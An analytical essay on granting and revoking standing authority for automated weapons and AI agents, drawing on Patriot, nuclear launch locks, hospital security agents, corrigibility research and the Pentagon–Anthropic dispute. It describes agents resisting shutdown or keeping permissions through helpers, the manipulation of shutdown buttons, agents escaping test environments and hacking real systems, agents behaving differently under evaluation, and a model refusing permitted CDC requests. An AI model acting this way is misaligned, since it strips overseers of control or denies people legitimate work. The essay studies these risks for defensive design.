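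This evidence strongly supports Blair's main point that before 1977 a crew already had whatever it needed to unlock the missiles. The Air Force's statement may be narrowly true if it did not regard the zeros as a code. HuffPost notes that a launch also involved simultaneous key turns, safes and verified launch codes. Two people would still have had to cooperate, but crews used the launch codes mainly to check whether an order was genuine, so the codes would not have stopped a crew that meant to launch without a genuine order.

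The change came in 1977 because Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crews, each on duty more often, and so decided to let one officer sleep during a shift. According to Blair, crews had long been sleeping on duty, in violation of the rule that two people must watch each other near nuclear controls. When the command officially allowed the practice, it had to add a working lock to compensate.

The National Security Agency and US Strategic Command now supply the codes, according to the U.S. Air Force's *The myth of the big red button*. The U.S. Air Force's *Code change* (2014) reports that Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana changed them at all 150 of its launch facilities and 15 control centers in July 2014. Changing the codes makes the old ones useless and also gives someone a reason to look at every lock.

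Users who tire of approving an AI agent's requests loosen its settings in much the same way. An agent that keeps notes between sessions may also save a one-time exception as a general preference. If an analyst tells it one busy night not to ask about the pharmacy server, it may still be following that instruction months later. The exception would not appear in the settings that an auditor inspects, so the owner needs to review the agent's notes as well.

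### Measuring erosion

Owners can look for erosion in the records of how people and agents use a standing permission, but each sign of it could also have an innocent explanation.

| Measure | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unused permissions | The agent holds 40 and has used 12 in 90 days | Some are for rare emergencies |
| Override rate (share of the agent's actions that people refuse or reverse) | A sudden rise, or a long fall toward zero | Unusual month, or a better agent |
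| False triggers | More responses without a real attack | New equipment that behaves oddly |
| Time since the last drill | More than a few months | A real incident served as a drill |
| Expired exceptions | "Temporary" settings past their end date | Someone renewed them but did not record it |

If staff normally reverse three of an agent's actions a month, chance alone will produce six or more reversals in about one month out of 12, so a single month with six is little evidence that anything has changed. Nine or more would happen by chance in only about one month out of 260, and would justify looking for a cause, such as a model update. After an update, the owner can run the old and new versions on the same recorded alerts and compare their decisions. The six agencies caution that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so the owner should keep watching live results too.

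A drill tests whether the response still works and whether staff can still stop it. If there is a 3 percent chance each month that something breaks the procedure, such as a changed phone number or a renamed server, the chance that the procedure no longer works is 9 percent three months after a drill and 31 percent after a year. Using the emergency permissions in a drill also shows which of them the agent still needs.

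Counts of reported problems are harder to interpret. Blair cites a list of nearly 1,500 incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons from 2009 to 2013, about 300 a year, ranging from mechanical failures to deliberate violations of safety rules. A unit that reports every fault will have a longer list than one that hides them. People also have reasons to stay silent. Segal points out that an employee who ran a fake recruiter's program would have to admit to job hunting to report it, and advises companies to promise beforehand not to punish anyone who reports such an incident.

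Someone other than a safeguard's operators should choose what to check and report the results to whoever granted the authority. By Blair's account, as part of a checklist, the Minuteman crews routinely checked the lock to make sure that nobody had accidentally dialed in anything other than zeros.

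## Withdrawing authority from fixed systems and from goal-directed agents

An owner who finds that a safeguard has weakened, or that an agent holds a permission nobody needs, must take the authority back. Revocation means withdrawing standing authority in practice as well as on paper. Its four parts are canceling the grant, removing the means to act, stopping actions under way, and undoing effects. A company that tells an employee to stop using its van has canceled the grant. It still has to get the keys back, recall the van if it is on the road, and repair any damage the employee has caused.

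### A Patriot battery ordered out of automatic mode

Suppose headquarters orders a Patriot battery out of automatic mode because friendly aircraft are about to cross the area. The order withdraws the computer's authority to fire, but the computer can still fire until the crew switches to semi-automatic mode or puts the launchers on standby. If an interceptor is already in the air, the crew can abort it until it hits.

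Commanders did only part of this in 2003. After the loss of the British Tornado, they put Patriot's launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The later order to make the launchers ready therefore let the computer fire again, and the Navy lost its F/A-18. By Hawley's account, radar interference had made a nonexistent ballistic missile appear on the screen, and the interceptor flew toward it, searched with its own seeker and found the jet. In other accounts, the computer misclassified the jet as a missile.

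An Army board recommended that the officer who had given the order be reprimanded for not aborting the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crew probably never knew that it had fired at a jet. An abort is generally a weak safeguard, because the crew has only the missile's short flight in which to discover a mistake that the display does not show.

Joseph Cirincione, who directed a congressional assessment of Patriot after the 1991 war, argued in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the Army should have stood the system down after the first loss until it knew the cause. That would have saved the Navy pilot, but it would also have left troops without their main defense against Iraqi ballistic missiles.

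After the second loss, commanders barred crews from putting launchers on fully automatic, according to *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* in the newsletter Trench Art. Under that ban alone, crews could still have decided to fire, but the Air Force's demand to approve every shot prevented that too.

### An agent with helpers, credentials and scheduled jobs

A Patriot battery's automatic authority depends on a few switches at known consoles, while an AI agent's authority can spread to other programs and companies. Suppose a hospital's security agent starts isolating healthy laptops at 2 a.m. because it mistakes a new backup program for an intruder. It holds a credential for the network controls, has started two helper agents, is partway through isolating one laptop, and has scheduled a job to isolate 12 more at 3 a.m.

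The analyst on duty first cancels the grant by recording that the agent may no longer isolate laptops. This settles who is responsible for what happens next. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes contracts for governing AI agents, notes that the revocation document would determine the legal status of anything the agent attempts afterwards. But the record alone may change nothing in practice. Similarly, the reported 1976 plan to withdraw nuclear pre-delegation apparently left one commander with some authority until 1992.

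Canceling one credential may not remove the agent's means of acting. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that the agent may already have used the credential to create another, or to set up a job that will never check it again. The hospital would have fewer of these to track down if the agent had never held the credential. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes systems in which an intermediary keeps the credentials and makes each request for the agent. In such a system, the analyst can cut off the agent at the intermediary.

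If an intruder takes over the agent, the hospital has to end its current session and remove its identity from every access list. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that such an agent may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other systems even after the session ends.

A different problem arises if one of the helpers also works for the pharmacy. Cutting off everything the agent started would stop the helper's work for the pharmacy, while leaving the helper alone would let it keep using the withdrawn authority. *VERA* (2026), a proposal for revocation among agents in different organizations, would let a shared helper keep any access it still has through an independent grant. Zhu and Wang add that the helper must explicitly switch its remaining work to that grant. Otherwise, a job that began under the hospital's withdrawn permission could continue under the pharmacy's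 name.

### Stopping work that has already started

If the analyst presses "cancel" while a laptop isolation is in progress, the isolation may still take effect. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested cancellation in six widely used frameworks for building agents. Small test programs, with no AI model involved, started an action, canceled the run and recorded whether the action still took effect. In every framework, at least one ordinary way of running the tool let the action take effect after the framework had reported the cancellation.

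Five of the frameworks can also pause for a person's approval before an action. In all five, another action that started in the same step went ahead during the pause, so a refusal came too late to stop it. These tests show that the gaps exist but not how often they do harm. Khan found that on more realistic tasks, models usually made changes one at a time, which avoids the approval gap.

Khan, like Zhu and Wang, places the remedy outside the agent, where the action takes effect. Zhu and Wang call it a fence. At the hospital, the system that disconnects laptops would refuse any request that relies on the withdrawn permission, whichever program sent it. That would stop the 3 a.m. job even if the analyst did not know about it. In Zhu and Wang's tests, a scheduled action still took effect in the three runs that relied on cancellation or on withdrawing the grant alone. The action was blocked in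 both runs that added a fence, and also after a restart. Khan's version adds about a millisecond to each change, so speed is no reason to leave it out, but it can stop only actions that pass through it.

The order of the steps also matters. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026), a design for testing AI agents, describes a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Shutting down the agent first would set off that task, so the analyst has to remove the trigger beforehand. If a service has to keep running, a trusted replacement should take over before the agent is shut down.

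Lu wants a separate program to check afterwards for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. Zhu and Wang's check can find that the authority is dead, that it is still live, or that its status is unknown. If an outside supplier's system doesn't reply, the status is unknown, and the analyst should assume the authority is still live.

### Undoing the effects

Reconnecting the laptops takes minutes, but the agent may also have saved a note that the backup program is malware. If the note stays, the agent will make the same mistake as soon as it gets its permission back. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists other things a cleanup should cover, including summaries, cached plans, permissions, shared files and anything the agent sent outside. Staff should quarantine these and record where they came from before deleting them, or they may destroy the evidence of what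 went wrong.

Few developers explain how they would do this. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public descriptions of agent systems and found that only two clearly covered rollback or recovery, while 38 covered it in part. Some systems may have controls that their developers did not describe.

Lu notes that shutdown cannot necessarily reverse a change to another organization's system or recover information that has left the owner's systems. Even when repair is possible, it can take far longer than withdrawal, as CrowdStrike's customers found in 2024. An owner should therefore base the amount of advance authority on the harm that would remain after prompt revocation.

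### What should trigger a withdrawal

An owner should choose the triggers before an attack, when nobody is under pressure to keep the agent running. The numbers below are examples.

| Trigger | Example at the hospital | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | A six-month permission reaches its end date | It ends unless a named person renews it |
| Lost contact | Staff cannot reach or monitor the agent for ten minutes | Keep only the mildest actions |
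| Changed surroundings | Night nurses move onto contractor accounts | Suspend any permission that mentions those accounts |
| Changed model | The supplier updates the agent's model | Suspend until the new version passes the old tests |
| Errors above a limit | Four wrong isolations in one night | Require approval for each action |
| Failed drill | Staff cannot stop the agent within five minutes | Withdraw until a drill succeeds |

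Most of these responses narrow the agent's authority without ending it. *Law at the Speed of AI* recommends narrowing it on terms both sides agreed to beforehand when full termination would cause heavy losses. The changed-model trigger resembles Directive 3000.09's rule that an approved weapon needs a new review once it has changed too much for the old approval to cover it.

A limit on errors has to allow for ordinary mistakes. Suppose the agent makes 20 decisions a night and gets 5 percent of them wrong. If a single error triggered withdrawal, the agent would lose its authority on 64 percent of nights. If it took four errors, the agent would lose its authority by chance about once in 63 nights. If the agent's error rate rose to 25 percent, the four-error limit would trigger withdrawal on 77 percent of nights.

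The end of a task should also trigger the withdrawal of authority. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested coding agents that received temporary permissions for one part of a job. All ten later attempts to reuse a permission failed under a system that withdrew it when that part was finished, and all ten succeeded under a system that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Ten attempts is a small test. The agents completed their tasks equally well under both systems.

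Software can also withdraw authority at the first warning sign. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes a test in which attacking agents found a fake credential, planted as bait, that no honest agent should use. Three agents used it within a minute of seeing it and lost their access on first use. Their next 58 requests failed, while other agents kept working. But in another run, a legitimate agent that already held the correct key chose the fake "leaked" one and lost its access too. An intruder who knew about such a trap could get a defensive agent's access revoked by leading it to the bait. A bank could reasonably let software act on the first warning to withdraw an agent's permission to shut down servers, but have a person confirm before the agent loses its permission to isolate a laptop.

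### Authority that lasts and authority that lapses

Some permissions last until someone cancels them, while others lapse unless renewed. With the second kind, a control server might renew the agent's permission every ten minutes. If the owner stops the renewals or can no longer reach the agent, the permission ends within ten minutes.

To keep control, someone who hijacks an agent with lasting authority only has to block the cancellation, for example by cutting the agent's connection to its owner. An intruder can also steal a forgotten permission and use it quietly, as the Colonial Pipeline attackers did with an old remote-access account. If grants must be renewed, an attacker can block the renewals instead. By overloading the control server, an intruder could disarm every defensive agent in the hospital within ten minutes and then begin the real attack.

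Retries protect an agent against chance failures. If one renewal in 1,000 fails by chance, an agent that needs 144 renewals a day will lose its authority about once a week without retries. If it can try three times in each period and the failures are independent, all three will fail only once in a billion periods. Retries don't help when an attacker has taken down the control server, because all three attempts then fail together. The control server should therefore sit outside the network that the agent defends and have a second route to the agent.

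The renewal requirement also has to cover an agent's helpers. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes credentials that remain valid only while the parent agent keeps proving that it is active. The expiry rules affect how long authority lasts after the owner stops renewing it. Suppose each credential lasts ten minutes and an agent can renew its helper's credential until its own expires. The helper can then act for up to 20 minutes after the owner's last renewal, and a helper's helper for up to 30. If no credential may expire later than its parent's, all of them expire within ten minutes of that renewal.

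Automatic renewal proves that the agent is still in contact, but not that anyone still wants it to have the permission. A server can keep renewing a pointless permission for years. A hospital therefore needs automatic renewal every few minutes for drastic actions, such as shutting down a server, and a person to renew every permission every few months. Mild actions don't need the short renewals, because an intruder gains more from disabling those actions than from misusing them.

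### Why an agent may have reason to keep its authority

A Patriot computer does nothing to stay in automatic mode, but an agent that pursues a goal might try to keep its permissions, because losing one usually makes the goal harder to reach. If the hospital's agent aims to keep intruders out and expects the analyst to revoke its authority at 3 a.m., starting more helpers at 2:55 may serve that goal. An agent with a goal and enough ability to plan could do this without fearing shutdown.

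*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. A corrigible agent lets people change it or turn it off and does not deceive them. It repairs broken safety controls, or at least reports them, and builds new agents only if those are corrigible too.

Soares and colleagues show why this is hard to design by imagining an agent with a shutdown button. The agent maximizes a score, earning points for doing its job if nobody presses the button and for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the job is worth 10 points and there is a 30 percent chance that somebody presses the button. By giving up one point of the job's value, the agent can lower that chance to 10 percent, perhaps by hiding a mistake, or raise it to 90 percent, perhaps by causing alarm.

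| Points for shutting down | Leaves the button alone | Makes a press less likely | Makes a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 13.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If shutting down is worth too little, the agent does best by preventing a press, and if it is worth too much, by provoking one. With these numbers, the agent leaves the button alone if shutting down is worth between about 5.5 and 10.2 points. That range exists only because manipulation loses the agent a point. If it lost nothing, the two outcomes would have to be worth exactly the same for the agent to leave the button alone. But an agent that values them equally has no reason to protect or repair the button. The designer would also have to know in advance what the job is worth and define a safe shutdown, which Soares and colleagues consider difficult in itself. None of the designs they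 examined met all their requirements.

Penalties for misbehavior don't solve the problem either, according to Soares and colleagues. An agent that loses points for deception still gains from misleading people in ways that the definition of deception misses. They prefer an agent with no such incentive to one that has the incentive but cannot act on it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) instead makes shutdown the agent's goal, so that an agent able to escape human control would turn itself off. Such an agent might provoke people into shutting it down, but the paper argues that this danger is not so serious. The design seems a poor fit for an agent defending a network, which would have a reason to stop working during an attack.

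All of this assumes an agent that consistently maximizes a score, and it is unclear how closely agents built on language models fit that description. In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported tests in which some models interfered with their own shutdown. The strongest criticism is that many of these tests also told the model to finish a task, so it may have been choosing between conflicting instructions rather than trying to preserve itself. Clearer instructions would fix that conflict but would not remove a motive for self-preservation. Until an owner knows which explanation is right, the limits on the agent have to work without its cooperation.

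### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) look for an agent that has an incentive to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is unsure what they are. It can act at once, bypassing the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off for a payoff of zero. If it waits, the human can let the action go ahead or switch the robot off.

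Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 99 percent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 1 percent chance of being worth -100.

- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.99 × 10 - 0.01 × 100 = 8.9.
- If it defers to a human who always judges correctly, the human blocks the bad case, and the expected value is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9.

The robot gains one point by deferring because the human knows something it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, deferring is never worse than acting, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by deferring.

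Real people make mistakes. The testers in Anthropic's approval study refused only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. If a reviewer refuses bad actions at that rate, deferring is worth about 9.04. If the reviewer also refuses 2 percent of good actions, the value falls to 8.84, and the robot does slightly better by acting without deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

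The game does not include any loss from delay, which is the main difficulty in a fast attack. If waiting for the human halves the value of the action, deferring is worth only 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, and the robot prefers to act. In this example, the robot should wait only if delay reduces the value by less than about 10 percent. If the value falls steadily to zero over a minute, it should wait no more than about six seconds.

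The robot's reasoning is the same as an owner's case for standing authority, and if its numbers are right, acting is the better choice. But if the true chance of disaster were 20 percent, acting would be worth -12 and deferring, even with the delay, would be worth 4. The robot would still act, because it believes the chance is 1 percent. The owner should therefore do this calculation beforehand, using error rates from tests, instead of leaving it to the agent during an attack.

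An agent that is too certain has less reason to defer to a human it knows makes mistakes, but one that is too uncertain defers so often that it is of little use, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes. The original paper also found that deferring loses more value when the robot has more actions to choose from, so deference is probably harder to get from a general-purpose agent than from one that can only isolate laptops.

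Soares and colleagues had already raised a deeper objection to relying on an agent's uncertainty. The agent may be unsure what people want and still use the wrong method to find out. In their example, the programmers tell an agent to maximize people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by complaining. The agent tries to learn which drugs satisfy people most, and resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

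The same difference would affect how the hospital's agent responds to revocation. If the agent thinks it may be wrong about the backup program, it can treat the analyst's order as evidence that the laptops are healthy, but if it is sure they are infected, it will treat the order as a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn the same thing elsewhere, it might disable the switch, find out for itself, and then decide whether to act.

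## The arguments for and against standing permissions

The off-switch game models when an agent should wait for a person, but an owner usually has to decide that before the agent starts work. The case for a standing permission rests on five premises, which must all hold for the same action: the attack moves faster than a person can approve a response, doing nothing would cause more harm than a mistaken response, someone can write the conditions in advance, the agent will keep to them, and the owner can withdraw the permission in time.

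### The attack outruns human approval

The 27-second intrusion and the missile that leaves a ship's officer under ten seconds are good evidence for this premise. In 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave the hypothetical example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that the United States had only 90 seconds to answer, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. But a trained operator with a prepared response could approve a shot in that time. Michael argued more persuasively that the operator might be unable to tell by eye what the interceptor was targeting. An operator with no independent evidence can't check the decision, so asking for approval only adds delay.

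Faster software can also give people more time to decide. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), a debate about AI in nuclear command, the defense consultant Sarah Mineiro said there are about 25 to 30 minutes to respond to an intercontinental missile. She wanted AI to sort the sensor data and work out flight paths so that people could spend more of that time deciding. For example, if analysis took 12 of 25 minutes and software cut it to two, people would have 23 minutes to decide instead of 13.

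This helps wherever analysis is the slow step, but not on a ship whose radar first detects the missile half a minute before impact. So an owner has to show separately for each kind of attack that approval is too slow, and can't infer it from the fastest kind.

### Inaction costs more than a mistaken response

Michael also asked who could oppose a laser that shoots down drones on its own over a base full of sleeping soldiers. The premise is convincing in that case, because a wrong shot would usually destroy one drone, while a drone that got through could kill many people. The *Stark* lost 37 sailors while its last-ditch gun was on standby.

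But a fair comparison uses averages for both attacks and mistakes, and it is easy to compare the worst attack with an ordinary mistake instead. Suppose one incoming rocket in five would hit something important and do 500 units of harm. The average loss from not responding is then 100. At Kabul airport in 2021, only one of the four rockets that got past the guns landed on the airfield, and it endangered nobody.

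Mistakes also vary in how much harm they do. The *Vincennes* killed 290 people in what its captain thought was self-defense. Michael's laser would be much harder to justify if medical helicopters landed at the base at night.

### Someone can write the conditions in advance

Aegis crews write conditions for automatic fire hours ahead and can test them on recorded air traffic. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS, who opposed Mineiro in the debate, answered with a case in which a simple rule would have failed. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received an alert that five American missiles were on their way. He thought a surprise attack would involve far more than five, and he knew that the satellite warning system was new. He correctly reported a malfunction.

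With hindsight, both of Petrov's reasons are easy to turn into rules. A system could ignore any alert of fewer than 50 missiles, and it could require confirmation from a second kind of sensor while the first is new. But somebody would have had to think of these rules beforehand, and an enemy who learned the threshold could get around the first rule by launching 49 missiles.

Scharre also argued that AI cannot adapt to situations outside its training data, and that nobody has data from a nuclear war. But AI can now cope with at least some unfamiliar problems, since the models that escaped OpenAI's test environment exploited a flaw that nobody had known about. A current model might well notice that an attack with five missiles makes little sense, but its owner wouldn't know beforehand which oddities it would miss.

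An owner can avoid much of this difficulty by limiting the agent's response, as with the hospital's list of 600 laptops, instead of describing every attack. The limit is enough only if the response would be tolerable even when the agent is wrong about the attack.

### The agent will keep to the conditions

Agents are harder to confine than fixed automatic systems, which can only follow their rules. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) expects that enforcing what advanced agents must not do will be far more difficult than directing them to a task. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, still thinks people must impose both the tasks and the prohibitions before agents are used anywhere near nuclear command.

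Anthropic's review of its hacking tests supports the concern, since agents got into real organizations' systems in about one run out of 23,500. At that rate, a company whose agents carried out 10,000 tasks a day would have an agent break into another organization's systems about every two days. The rate in ordinary work would probably be much lower, because the agents in the tests had instructions to hack.

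Supporters of standing permissions can reply that an agent's cooperation matters little if the agent cannot break the conditions. This version of the premise is stronger because an owner can test a technical limit directly, but it is still uncertain, since OpenAI's agents got through the same service twice.

### The owner can withdraw the permission in time

The premise that a supervisor can stop an agent's mistakes conflicts with the claim that attacks are too fast for human approval. A person who is too slow to approve a response is probably also too slow to stop a wrong one. Suppose an agent disconnects a laptop every two seconds, and its supervisor needs a minute to notice the mistake and stop it. By then, 30 laptops are offline. If the agent can disconnect only one laptop every 12 minutes, the supervisor can stop it after the first.

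Software can withdraw the permission faster than the supervisor can, but it needs some sign of error that the agent missed, such as a wave of calls from staff who can't log in. That sign may arrive late, and when the response is a missile launch, there may be no time for any sign to appear.

Withdrawing a standing permission therefore limits the harm from repeated mistakes much better than the harm from a single large one. The premise holds for small actions with a cap on their number, but mostly fails for an action that does all its harm at once.

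### A decision rule

An owner who has doubts about the premises can put numbers on some of them. Suppose an alert arrives, and let

- p be the chance that the alert is real,
- q be the chance that a person answers a real alert in time,
- L be the loss if nobody responds to a real attack,
- W be the harm of responding to a false alert, and
- h be the chance that a person wrongly approves a response to a false alert.

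Under standing authority, the response always goes ahead. If it completely stops any real attack, the only expected harm comes from responding to false alerts and equals (1 - p)W, where p is the probability that an alert is real and W is the harm from responding to a false one.

Under case-by-case authorization, a real attack does its damage if nobody answers in time, which costs p(1 - q)L on average. A false alert does harm if the person approves the response, which costs (1 - p)hW. Standing authority therefore costs less when

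p(1 - q)L > (1 - p)(1 - h)W.

The left side is the loss that acting at once prevents, and the right side is the harm that a person would have prevented by refusing. The table uses p = 0.9, L = 100 and h = 0.3.

| W | q | Left side | Right side | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2 | 72 | 3.5 | Standing authority |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 72 | 700 | Case-by-case authorization |
| 200 | 0.2 | 72 | 14 | Standing authority |
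| 200 | 0.9 | 9 | 14 | Case-by-case authorization |

The first row might describe cutting off a laptop, and the second shutting down a hospital's systems. The two rows differ only in the harm of a mistake, which reverses the answer even though the attack is equally fast in both. The answer changes at a W of about 1,030. The last two rows show the effect of preparing a response in advance. A person who can answer 90 percent of real alerts in time, instead of 20 percent, is worth asking even when a mistake does only moderate harm.

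The rule leaves out the possibility that a response fails to stop a real attack, which lowers the benefit of acting at once. It also leaves out the possibility that a person refuses a response to a real attack, which has the same effect as a lower q. The hospital's decision about isolating its wards followed the same rule, with q and h both at zero.

When W is very large, applying the rule requires knowing the share of real alerts more precisely than anyone does. At a W of 10,000 and a q of 0.2, the rule recommends case-by-case authorization if 98 percent of alerts are real but standing authority if 99 percent are. A defender who has seen 50 alerts can't tell those rates apart, so it is sensible to keep asking a person before such actions.

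An adversary can also lower p by sending fake alerts. At p = 0.9, nine alerts in ten are real. If an attacker adds 20 fakes for every nine real alerts, p falls to 0.3. With W at 50, the two sides are 24 and 24.5, so standing authority narrowly loses its advantage. But the fakes may also overwhelm the analyst. If q falls to zero, the left side rises to 30 and standing authority regains its advantage.

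An owner should therefore use the values of p and q that an enemy could cause, as well as those from a quiet month. The cap on total responses also helps.

### Escalation between automatic systems

The calculation treats each alert separately, but a response can provoke the next attack if the other side also has automatic systems. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre warns of a "flash war", in which machines on both sides escalate a fight before people can intervene, and compares it with the stock market's flash crash of May 6, 2010. A large automated sell order reached the market when investors were already nervous, and high-speed trading programs reacted to the falling prices and to one another. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, much of it within minutes. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, after which prices began to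 recover. The market regained most of the loss that afternoon.

Scharre argues that an exchange can halt trading for everyone, but nobody can halt the fighting between two armies in the same way. The exchanges also canceled some of the most extreme trades afterwards, which is impossible with a missile strike.

Suppose two countries' agents answer each other every two seconds, and each reply is 50 percent stronger than the attack before it. After 20 seconds, the tenth reply is 58 times as strong as the first attack. If each reply is 10 percent weaker instead, the tenth is only about a third as strong as the first attack, and the exchange dies out. So a limit that keeps every reply weaker than the attack it answers could prevent a flash war, if both sides measure attacks the same way. They may not, because each side knows its own intentions but has to guess the other's.

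Scharre's comparison is an analogy, and no war is known to have started this way. The argument is still a good reason to withhold advance permission to strike back. It is a weak reason to withhold permission from an agent that only disconnects its owner's laptops, because that gives the enemy's system nothing to respond to.

Escalation can also build up inside one country's forces. Shanahan worries that an error in one AI model could spread to others that rely on its output, while people under stress trust the result too much. An enemy could add to the confusion with faked recordings of a leader. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is nonbinding and doesn't cover the conventional and cyber systems in which such escalation could start.

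### Responsibility for unlawful harm

After authorizing the fire that wounded two Rangers in Afghanistan, Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own. Under standing authority, it can be much less clear who should take responsibility, since the candidates include the officer who wrote the conditions, the operator who switched the system on, the engineers and the supplier. Just Security finds it unclear, for example, whether a commander is responsible if a drone swarm breaks the law of war by hunting down single tanks after its target formation has scattered.

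Supporters of standing permissions can reply that one named person should sign each grant and accept responsibility for its results. This works well if the signer could foresee what the system would do. An officer who loads four conditions into Aegis can fairly answer for any aircraft that meets them. It is harder to blame the signer for a step the agent chose itself, unless the mistake was letting the agent choose its own steps. In practice, blame may also fall on the person closest to the firing, as when an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer involved in the 2003 loss of the Navy jet.

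The law also limits what an owner may do with the decision rule. The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, even when the expected loss is large enough to make almost any response look worthwhile. It also requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target. A crew with 20 seconds can do less than planners with a day, so the speed of an attack may excuse a limited check by the crew, but it doesn't excuse the people who had months to write the conditions.

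### The moral objection

Some people would object to machines that decide to kill even if the machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Ramos argues that a computer compares pixels with patterns it has learned and does not see a child or a rifle, which Ramos calls computing, not judging. Scharre made a related point in the nuclear debate, that Petrov knew millions of people could die and a machine would never feel sick at the thought of being wrong. On this view, a decision to kill should be made by a person who understands what killing is. A lower error rate does not answer this objection, so a larger W in the decision rule can't represent it.

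The objection does not apply to most actions for which standing authority is useful. Nobody is aboard an incoming missile or drone, and disconnecting a laptop kills no one directly. It does apply to firing automatically at a crewed aircraft, but a person who approves a label on a screen within four seconds gives the pilot very little of the consideration the objection demands. Refusing to let the machine fire could also lead to the deaths of the people it defends, who never agreed to take that risk.

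The objection is strongest against planned attacks on people, where a person has time to think. Ramos's experience also complicates it, because Ramos cared about the outcome and was still wrong. Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor data and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome, with a person still making the decision.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Many of these arguments came up in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over its Claude models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

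The Pentagon's main argument was about who decides. Defense Secretary Hegseth demanded unrestricted access for every lawful purpose and accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Michael said the department needed a supplier that would not back out in the middle of an operation. He also said that Anthropic had offered exceptions for the hypersonic missile and for a drone swarm, but that case-by-case exceptions could not work because nobody could predict every use of AI over the next 20 years.

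Anthropic mainly argued that the technology was not ready. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, accepted in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the military makes military decisions and that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense. But he wrote that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

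Missile defense became the test case. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) quotes a defense official who said Michael had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile. The official summed up Amodei's answer as an offer to work it out if the Pentagon called. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defense. Michael later told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call in real time for an exception.

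Both sides say that Anthropic was willing to allow missile defense, but they disagree about whether the permission depended on a phone call. Requiring a call would be an especially bad form of case-by-case authorization, because the person answering would be outside the chain of command and would know less than the crew. If Anthropic asked for this, the Pentagon was right to refuse.

Missile defense is a limited test case because the argument for standing permissions is strongest there. Nobody is aboard the missile, there is little time, and Michael noted that an intercept in space carries little risk. Agreement about missile defense therefore provides almost no guidance on a drone that hunts people in a city. It is also unclear what a language model would add to existing fire-control software in a 90-second intercept.

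Michael's point about the next 20 years also creates a problem for the Pentagon. If nobody can predict how the military will use AI, it is harder to believe that officials can write safe conditions for it in advance. The Pentagon could reasonably reply that it would write them for one weapon at a time under Directive 3000.09, but its case would then depend on a review process that exempts some defensive weapons and that the deputy secretary can waive.

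On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and challenges only the designation. In August the California court found that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

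That concern combines the risk that the supplier might switch the model off with the risk that the model might refuse a request. On the first, the California court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and that its restrictions exist only in the contract. The second has happened, though not in a military operation. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A military that gives any AI agent standing authority needs to test for unexpected refusals as well as mistaken shots, whoever supplies the model.

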